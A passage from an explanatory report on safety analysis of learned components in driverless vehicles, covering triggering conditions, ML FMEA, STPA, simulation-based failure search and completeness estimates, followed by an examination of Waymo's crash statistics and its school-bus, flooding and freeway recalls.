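*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, by Cieslik and colleagues, gives five groups of triggering conditions that can serve as prompts:

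- the environment, such as weather and light
- the infrastructure, such as road layout and objects on the road
- communication problems and other interference
- other road users
- the vehicle's own perception and manoeuvres

Analysts can also work from the system's design. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) examines a program that plans a vehicle's path, using methods that the standard recommends, including analysis of the operating domain, the dependencies between functions, and common triggering conditions.

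A condition on the list is only a suspected cause of failure until someone tests it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) proposes comparing a function's performance with and without the condition, and finding the level at which the condition starts to affect performance. The shuttle's makers could stage the same encounters on dry and wet asphalt after dark, then vary the amount of water. If rain proved to be the trigger, they could suspend the service on rainy nights. This would lower the detector's average miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, and the failure rate in the fault tree from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

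This works well for conditions that somebody suspects. But according to the same proposal, the real world contains infinitely many triggering conditions, too many to cover manually. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones.

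*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, found no objective definition of the boundary between known and unknown scenarios and concluded that it depends on who is judging. Uber's operators knew that people cross away from crosswalks, but the software's designers had not provided for them properly. Counting a scenario as known therefore helps little unless someone has also checked how the system responds to it.

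Analysts have to estimate the risk from unknown scenarios largely from measured performance, because those scenarios are not on the list. Measuring rare failures this way again requires long test times.

### Examining how developers trained the component

If analysts can't list causes inside the component, they can list mistakes people might make while building it. Manufacturers already use a version of FMEA for production processes. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply it to training in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025). Most of them work at Torc Robotics, the driverless-truck developer that published the proposal.

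They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. For each step, a template lists possible failures, their causes and the usual precautions, and the team adds severity, occurrence and detection ratings. The following examples are simplified.

| Step | What can go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | The data arrive late and reflect the wrong season | State the required season, weather and time of day |
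| Validate the model | The test set does not represent real use | Test with real-world data |
| Deploy the model | The model keeps learning in service and picks up errors | Switch off learning in service |

The first row could help the shuttle's makers. If they had collected all their images between April and September, they would have none from wet November evenings. A reviewer could notice this gap before training started, without knowing which people the detector would later miss.

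The method can't identify those people. D'Amour and colleagues showed that detectors that differ only in their random seed can have different weaknesses, but such detectors would all have the same process worksheet. A clean worksheet is therefore evidence of careful work, and only indirect evidence of how the component behaves.

Some of the template's precautions also fit their failures poorly. For example, it lists automated tuning of the settings as a precaution against a badly chosen algorithm, but tuning may only optimize the wrong algorithm. The template also keeps the risk priority number and its flaws. Schmitt and colleagues offer the method as one part of a larger safety case and say a proof of concept is still to come. They suggest using the template as a checklist so that teams don't miss critical steps, but they don't measure how many real training mistakes it would catch.

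### Correct outputs that cause harm

A list of a learned component's errors omits cases in which the component is right but the vehicle still does something dangerous. Smith and his co-authors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and NASA's Ames Research Center proposed "hazard contribution modes" to cover these cases. They judge accuracy by how close an output is to the true or best answer, and safety by whether the output pushes the whole system past a safety limit. They also distinguish behaviour that developers expect after validation from unexpected behaviour.

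| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car precisely locates a lane marking that is no longer valid and follows it | Sensor errors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, normally a good choice, when the rules require both aircraft to bank right | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

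To use the table, an analyst looks for a hazardous example of a component's output for each cell. Suppose the shuttle estimated a person's distance from the height of the outline that the detector draws. If a hedge half hid someone, the detector might outline only the visible half, as the annotators did in the training images. This outline would pass a test, but it would be too short, so the shuttle would overestimate the person's distance and brake late.

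The distinction between expected and unexpected failure modes matters mainly for choosing protections. Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can largely prevent expected modes with better training data and with training objectives that penalise unsafe outputs. For unexpected modes, they rely more on monitoring during operation and on independent backups, such as the shuttle's lidar stop function.

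The four categories are so broad that almost any hazardous output fits one of them, but this does not make an analyst's list complete. The table has a cell for unexpected errors, but the analyst must think of the errors to put in it. Once the analyst has listed the pedestrian in dark clothes, that case is no longer unexpected, but the list still lacks the cases nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues call the scheme a guide to systematic thinking, not an exhaustive list, and recommend using it alongside FMEA.

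### Treating the learned component as part of a control loop

STPA suits learned systems better than a parts list because it begins with dangerous commands and does not require anything to break. In Tempe, one of these was a brake command that came too late. An analyst looking for the causes could have found the one-second delay, the changing labels and the inattentive operator, and seen that each protection depended on another that might be absent, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

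Some of the work on learned systems is exploratory. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three AI projects, including one on a system that learned insulin dosing by trial and reward and one on programs that generate images from text. For the insulin project, the lead author met monthly with two researchers for eight months, and for the image generators held eight interviews and a 15-person workshop. The lead author then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. This check can expose an implausible hazard or an obvious gap, but it does not measure how many hazards are missing.

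The German study *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) used STPA to find triggering conditions for an automated vehicle. It derived 103 distinct loss scenarios from a single example hazard, judged 55 of them relevant to ISO 21448, and linked those 55 to 18 example triggering conditions, through up to seven insufficiencies each. The study concluded that the approach is useful early in development, but left open how to check its thoroughness and whether it would work for a larger analysis. The doubt about larger analyses is reasonable, given how many scenarios came from one hazard.

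For the shuttle, an STPA scenario might read "the braking software receives no report of a person, although someone is in the path". This scenario connects the miss to the rest of the system and may suggest a better safeguard. But the analyst would still need the information missing from the FMEA row to explain why the detector produced no report.

### Searching for failures in simulation

A search program can try combinations of conditions that nobody would think to list. Developers describe a scenario with adjustable features, such as a pedestrian's position and speed, and define a safety margin that becomes negative when the vehicle gets too close. The program runs the scenario, records the margin, changes the features and tries again.

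Trying every combination of scenario features soon becomes impractical. Eight features with ten possible values each give 100 million combinations, and running one per second would take more than three years. Search programs can save time by trying variations of the scenarios that came closest to a collision.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to generate the scenarios. Each one is a structured text file that describes a layout, which the game engine Unity turns into a simulation. If the vehicle's navigation software violates a safety limit, the framework flags the layout as an unknown, unsafe scenario under ISO 21448. It also stores the layout with the measured result so developers can use both as evidence in a safety case.

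The layouts represent the world as a grid of positions rather than as realistic images. They can describe a narrow passage, clutter or a blocked view, but not reflections, so a search over them will not discover that headlights reflecting off wet asphalt confuse a camera. A more realistic simulator would widen the search, but flaws in the simulator might cause some of the failures it found, so developers would need to reproduce them with real sensors.

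*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) also aims to find new conditions. When a statistical test would normally lead researchers to reject a hypothesis, its method adds a new triggering condition to the model instead. This can reveal that the list is incomplete, but people still have to work out what the new condition corresponds to on the road.

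A search does not measure how often failures occur. If it finds 40 dangerous layouts, they may all be variations of one problem, and that problem may be common on campus or almost impossible there. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, since the vehicle may be safe or the program may have searched in the wrong places.

### How complete are the lists?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of a learned component's failures any of these methods finds. Measuring it directly would require a complete list of failures to compare with, and no such list exists. Researchers can still compare one list with another, or with the failures that later occur.

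Evidence from hospitals suggests that lists of failure modes have gaps even when the work is familiar. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator at a British radiotherapy centre listed 34 failure modes for lung treatment and asked colleagues to rate them separately. For half of the modes, the ratings for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. A team meeting then removed two modes and added four, making 36. The first list had missed those four although the staff knew the process and could describe each step.

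Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, designed a broader check in which two hospital teams each carried out an FMEA on the use of the same two antibiotics. The researchers compared the teams' descriptions of the process with direct observation, presented the findings to other staff, and compared them with the hospital's incident reports. Makers of learned systems could similarly ask two teams to predict triggering conditions and compare both lists with near misses in service.

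The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 20 conditions that might make the shuttle's detector fail, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's conditions. If it found half of all conditions, there are about 30 in total:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

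The teams have 25 different conditions between them, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every condition was equally easy to think of. In practice both teams will think of rain and neither may think of a carnival costume, so the true number missing is probably higher.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that coverage is difficult to check without a systematic method such as STPA. That seems right, but following every step does not guarantee a complete set of hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) acknowledges that different analysts would plausibly produce different sets of hazards from the same sources. It regards this as normal for such methods, which still require judgement but make it open to review.

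Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. They tested their software on real analyses by engineers and researchers. Agreement with an existing analysis is good evidence that a tool can save time, but weak evidence that it finds every hazard, because the comparison would not reveal a hazard that both the tool and the original analysts missed.

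AI-assisted safety tools also introduce hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools, and the hazards it identifies include an unlogged request to the language model, a tampered system description that distorts the analysis, and a report issued with unresolved errors. Controls on these hazards would make an analysis easier to audit, but a fully traceable analysis can still omit a condition that causes an accident.

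Records from service provide a check that depends less on anyone's imagination. Suppose the shuttle fleet records 22 detector misses in a year and engineers sort them by circumstance. If six of those circumstances occurred only once, a formula named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next miss will involve a new circumstance:

chance of a new circumstance = circumstances seen only once / total misses = 6 / 22 ≈ 27 percent

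The makers would then know their list is far from complete. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 22 misses, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide the circumstances. It also applies only while the detector and operational profile stay the same.

### Filling in the detector's row

An analyst can list the detector's possible outputs much more completely than its possible inputs. The detector's task is to report where people are, in time for the shuttle to stop. The detector can fail by missing a person, reporting one too late or in the wrong place, losing someone it had already found, or reporting a person who isn't there. The analyst can write this list before training, and it stays valid after retraining if the task hasn't changed.

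Engineers can also work out the effects of a detector failure by analysis, because the brakes and written rules determine what the shuttle does after each output. If the detector loses someone it had already found, an engineer can check whether the shuttle keeps braking or moves off again. The makers can require the shuttle to wait until the path has been clear for several seconds, whatever made the detector lose the person.

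Engineers need data to establish causes and rates. They can suggest that reflections cause the misses on rainy nights, but they need a test to find out whether that is true and how often it happens. The row for "misses a person" then becomes at least two.

| Circumstance | Miss rate | Source of the rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy night | 5.05% | Staged encounters on wet asphalt | Suspend the service or improve the detector |
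| All other circumstances | 0.05% | Representative tests and near misses in service | Rely on the lidar stop function and investigate every miss |

When the makers identify another triggering condition, they can move it from the last row into a separate row with its own rate and response. But they can never delete the last row, because they cannot list every circumstance the shuttle might meet.

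## What do crash rates and defect investigations say about the same robotaxis?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has far better crash statistics than human drivers. It also issued at least five safety recalls of its driving software between December 2025 and November 2026. The statistics are a large-scale example of performance-distribution analysis. The recalls belong to failure-mode analysis, although the failures were found on public roads instead of on a worksheet.

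### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and publishes the differences between those estimates and its cars' crashes. These differences imply the following counts.

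| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise rate. If the estimate for human drivers is right, Waymo's true rate is probably between 85 and 99 percent lower than the human rate. Results for single cities can be even less certain. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there on average, and about 15 percent of the time they would have had none.

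The comparison depends on how well the human benchmark matches Waymo's driving. Waymo builds the benchmark from mileage and police-reported crashes for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Matching location matters because crash rates differ greatly between places. The benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

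Koopman objects that a company can make its cars look safer by comparing their easy driving with harder human driving. Weighting by location partly answers this objection. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the weighting doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also have to use the same unit. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

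Under-reporting has the opposite effect, making human drivers look safer than they are. About 32 percent of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo must report every injury crash to the federal government. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure to account for the missing crashes. Without this correction, its advantage in injury crashes would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

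San Francisco has a large influence on the total because it accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If the city's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75 percent.

### An independent analysis

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS, the insurers' research institute, accounted for under-reporting by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi records instead of adding the human crashes missing from police records. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot.

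Teoh and his co-authors started with 977 incidents involving several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened under manual control. That left 736 with a usable description. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. 159 crashes met this standard, and 64 of them involved driverless Waymo cars.

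Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, which made Waymo's 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to the company's own figure although the method and the period were different.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the result less favourable to Waymo. A harder problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify similar descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified only 7 of these. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but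 they depend on the same text. The IIHS study also relies on Waymo for its mileage, so much of the data in this independent analysis comes from the company.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, where the comparison depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The IIHS benchmark for injury crashes there is 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's own benchmark. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's concentrates on the streets its cars use most and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was still about 76 percent lower than the IIHS benchmark.

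In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate by 3 percent in the paper and by 4 percent in the accompanying IIHS press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Both figures come from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one-eighth to almost four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

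Waymo has one advantage unrelated to driving skill. Its car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so nobody inside could get hurt. Jang found that 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of similar human crashes. The share was 44 percent when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap with human crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. That is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of Waymo's lower crash rate.

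### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough in its cities for a statistically significant result. On surface streets in the four urban areas studied by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. As a rough guide, human drivers at that rate would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

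Waymo's count of serious crashes, which includes any fatal ones, is about three, so Waymo has had at most about three fatal crashes unless some police reports are missing. The strength of the evidence depends on the exact number.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of that many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo could reasonably claim a lower rate of fatal crashes than the benchmark if it had no more than one such crash, but with two or three the difference would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The benchmark is approximate because it leaves out Atlanta and does not match the distribution of Waymo's driving.

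Under the zero-failure bound, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would support the claim. This is about half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million because the city rate is higher and counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes rather than deaths. Measuring the rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 fatal crashes, or 4.4 billion miles even at the human rate.

Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many human errors, but it could still make errors that human drivers would not.

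### How an update sent cars past school buses

In Texas and elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the children are clear. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for these buses and then drove on too early. The fullest explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

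Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking vehicles with priority, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the two features then interacted dangerously.

1. A car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus.
2. From its new predictions, the software determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
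3. The software gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped.
4. The car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then passed it. In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in these incidents and found the cause. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

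The feature for priority vehicles existed before August without causing this behaviour. It became dangerous only in combination with the new predictions, so developers could miss this functional insufficiency by testing each part separately. As with the changing labels in Tempe, they could have found it by tracing the effect of a wrong output, here "wrongly determines that the car is blocking a bus", without knowing its cause. Waymo's remedy also addresses the effect, by stopping the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

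Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. It recalled the software anyway, so even Waymo did not treat the comparison with human drivers as decisive.

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo completed the update, one of its cars again passed a stopped school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus was picking up children on a road with two through lanes in each direction. The Waymo car, which was empty, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

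Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise a car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it did the same, and none of the cars crashed.

This failure differed from the one in the recall because the car stopped correctly before a person gave it wrong information. Remote assistance is supposed to help in unusual situations, but here it led the car to abandon a safe response. Nothing stopped the car from acting on the wrong answer that morning. An analyst could list "wrong answer" as a failure mode of the assistant and ask what safeguard would keep the car from acting on it.

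Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance followed industry best practices. An auditor can check training and procedures, but how well the safeguard works also depends on how often assistants give wrong answers and what the car does when they do. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause for this incident or the others in Austin.

### Did the software update work?

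*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quoted Waymo in December 2025 as saying that its November updates had meaningfully improved performance. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate, after finding that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation took place after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the update failed. It opened the query to find out and to identify what caused the later incidents.

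Waymo responded that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Both statements can be true, and neither includes a failure rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was finished, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the following twelve. Most of the incidents would have happened after the update, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen further.

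A lack of citations is also weak evidence. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to one. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when cars meet few school buses.

Austin's school district has cameras on its buses, which should make its count more consistent. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from a NHTSA official to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents by 24 November 2025. Education Week (2026) gives 23 by late January. So the violations continued after the update, apparently more slowly, although the later period includes the winter holidays.

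To find out whether the update worked, investigators need to know how often Waymo cars met a stopped school bus before and after it. Waymo should be able to estimate this from its cars' recordings. If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses and passed none illegally, the company could claim with 95 percent confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the stopped buses they meet.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

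Four later recalls concern other situations.

| Recall | Cars affected | Dangerous behaviour | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows but does not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Avoid such roads when flooding is likely |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters a closed freeway work zone and drives on at speed | Restrict freeway driving |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters a closed freeway lane and continues | Restrict, then halt, freeway driving |
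| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Moves off before a police officer permits it | Update the software |

The flooding recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. A test of detection alone would have missed this failure, because the car recognised the hazard but responded to it badly.

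The first freeway recall followed six entries into closed work zones around Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May (The Washington Times, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the car did not recognise the work zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason resembles the school-bus defect, in which the software also pursued a sensible aim at the wrong time.

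According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a permanent remedy. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on the November recalls, reports that Waymo cars again entered closed lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then tightened its restrictions, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

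California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in mid-November, and the company then halted freeway driving across the United States. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the events involving closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two November recalls cover all of the company's driverless cars.

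Restricting the operating domain is the quickest way to control a hazard when nobody yet has a fix. It works only if the company can tell where the hazard will occur. The three entries on 9 November show that this is hard on freeways, where lanes can close at short notice. Staying off freeways altogether removes the problem but reduces the service.

The recall over manual traffic control did involve a collision. In May, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection on a police officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. After it cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had not retained the officer's instruction while the officer was hidden. Uber's software failed similarly in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

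### Why the crash rates do not show these defects

The known school-bus cases involved no crashes, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash count. The closed-lane cases would not have counted even with a collision, because the published comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

One serious collision beside a school bus would barely have changed Waymo's crash-rate results. If a car had badly injured a child, serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and Waymo's advantage in such crashes would have fallen from 95 to 93 percent. Its advantage in injury crashes would still have been 82 percent.

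A Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The crash belongs in the injury statistics even if investigators conclude that no driver could have avoided it. Those statistics exclude the illegal passes, although Waymo has acknowledged a defect.

Waymo also combines the results of all its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. But a fault that lasts two months has little effect on a record covering several years.

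Incident reports can establish that a dangerous behaviour exists and help engineers find its cause, but they do not show how common it is. Austin's 23 incidents might represent 1 in 50 encounters with a stopped school bus, or 1 in 5,000. The robotaxis' injury-crash rate in Austin is 84 percent below the city's benchmark. This does not contradict the incident reports, because the rate measures how often people get hurt in crashes with the cars, while the reports describe what the cars do near school buses.

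Illegal school bus passes could be compared with avoided crashes by estimating how many injuries the passes cause. If Waymo's cars illegally passed 100 school buses a year, and one pass in 10,000 injured a child, there would be one injury per century, which is tiny next to the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided. If both guesses were a hundred times too low, there would be 100 injuries a year, which would be substantial by comparison.

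### Is it enough to beat the average driver?

The case for Waymo on surface streets is strong by the standard of positive risk balance, which compares a system's total harm with that of what it replaces. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could reduce their benefit by adding traffic. But with 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five times the distance they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing automated vehicles when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones.

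One objection to comparing robotaxis with the average driver is that the human crash rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and his co-authors write that a lower rate does not by itself make a robotaxi service "safe". In its own tests, Waymo uses a stricter comparison, a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. It cannot turn this into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. An insurance study by Waymo and Swiss Re found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for recent models driven by people. This accounts for the advantage of newer cars, but not for the difference between average and careful drivers.

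Koopman and Widen raise a different objection, that a good average is not enough because a driverless vehicle also has to meet legal and ethical constraints. The law already treats human drivers this way. A driver who has gone 30 years without a crash still gets a fine for passing a stopped school bus.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school, and Atlanta's school district made a similar request. The districts are concerned about children at bus stops, who bear the risk from this defect, while everyone on the road shares the benefit of fewer crashes.

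It's unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. If Waymo stopped operating at those hours, some of its passengers would travel with human drivers, who crash more often and break this law too. Still, the districts had a reasonable case for a temporary halt. Every car with the faulty software could make the same mistake, children could do little to protect themselves, and Waymo had not yet shown that its update worked. The case for a permanent halt is much weaker, and would depend on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass stopped buses.

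Regulators also consider individual defects, not just averages. US law defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk, and NHTSA can act on a dangerous defect before anyone gets hurt. A manufacturer cannot avoid a recall by showing that the rest of the vehicle is unusually safe.

Besides its comparison with manual driving, the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles come to about 11 million hours. The regulation also requires vehicles to obey traffic rules, regardless of their death rate.

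UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, sets a higher standard than the average driver. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable collision that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. It must also follow the traffic rules of the country it is in. Neither regulation determined the outcome in Austin, but under both, a good crash record would not excuse a car that broke the law at a school bus.

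### What Waymo's release decisions rest on

Waymo uses a set of internal procedures called its Safety Framework to decide before each release whether its cars are safe enough, and does not claim that its crash statistics prove they are. It then explains and supports the decision in a safety case, whose main goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. The company groups hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks the evidence against them. The evidence covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company operates the service.

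The crash statistics come afterwards. If cars that passed the process go on to have few crashes, that is a reason to trust the process for later releases and new cities. This order makes sense because a new release has no crash record on public roads before it enters service.

Waymo aims for the absence of unreasonable risk, not just a better average, so the company and its critics disagree less about the criterion than the public argument suggests. It is harder to decide how far outsiders should trust Waymo's own judgement that it has met this goal.

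Low crash rates are good evidence that the process controls the hazards that most often cause crashes, but they are little evidence that it controls rare hazards or dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. The August 2025 release is a more useful test of those. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release, but whatever checks this one passed did not catch that the car could stop for a school bus and then drive on too soon. The release went into wide use in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Waymo found the cause through its monitoring within about six weeks, before anyone was hurt.

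Outsiders could judge the process better if Waymo published, for each release, how often its cars met situations such as a stopped school bus or a closed lane, and how often they responded wrongly. In its study, IIHS makes the more modest request that all companies report their mileage by month and place. Waymo is currently the only company that publishes enough data for researchers to calculate a crash rate.

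## How can the two analyses be joined in one argument?

A safety argument can use failure-mode analysis to identify dangerous situations, how severe the harm could be in each, and the circumstances that could defeat several safeguards at once. It can then use measurement to estimate how often each situation occurs in use and how often each safeguard fails in it. For example, no one could have learned from Waymo's crash statistics why its cars drove past school buses, and engineers who understood the software fault would still have needed to count how many buses the cars passed.

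For a vehicle with a learned detector and a backup, both kinds of information fit into one formula:

hazard rate = encounter rate × (sum over all situations of [share of encounters × detector miss rate × backup failure rate] + other failures per encounter)

The miss rate and the backup failure rate have to be the rates in that situation, because averages over all situations can give a very different answer.

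### The shuttle's common cause

The campus shuttle's fault tree used one average failure rate for the detector (1 miss in 1,000) and one for the lidar stop function (1 failure in 100). The makers already know that the detector does worse on rainy nights. Suppose an engineer asks what else rain could affect and points out that raindrops scatter laser pulses. The makers test the stop function on rainy nights and find that it fails in 20 percent of cases. At other times it fails in 0.81 percent, so its average is still 1 percent.

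| Situation | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Stop function fails | Contribution to joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights | 1% | 5.05% | 20% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All other times | 99% | 0.05% | 0.81% | 0.04 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |

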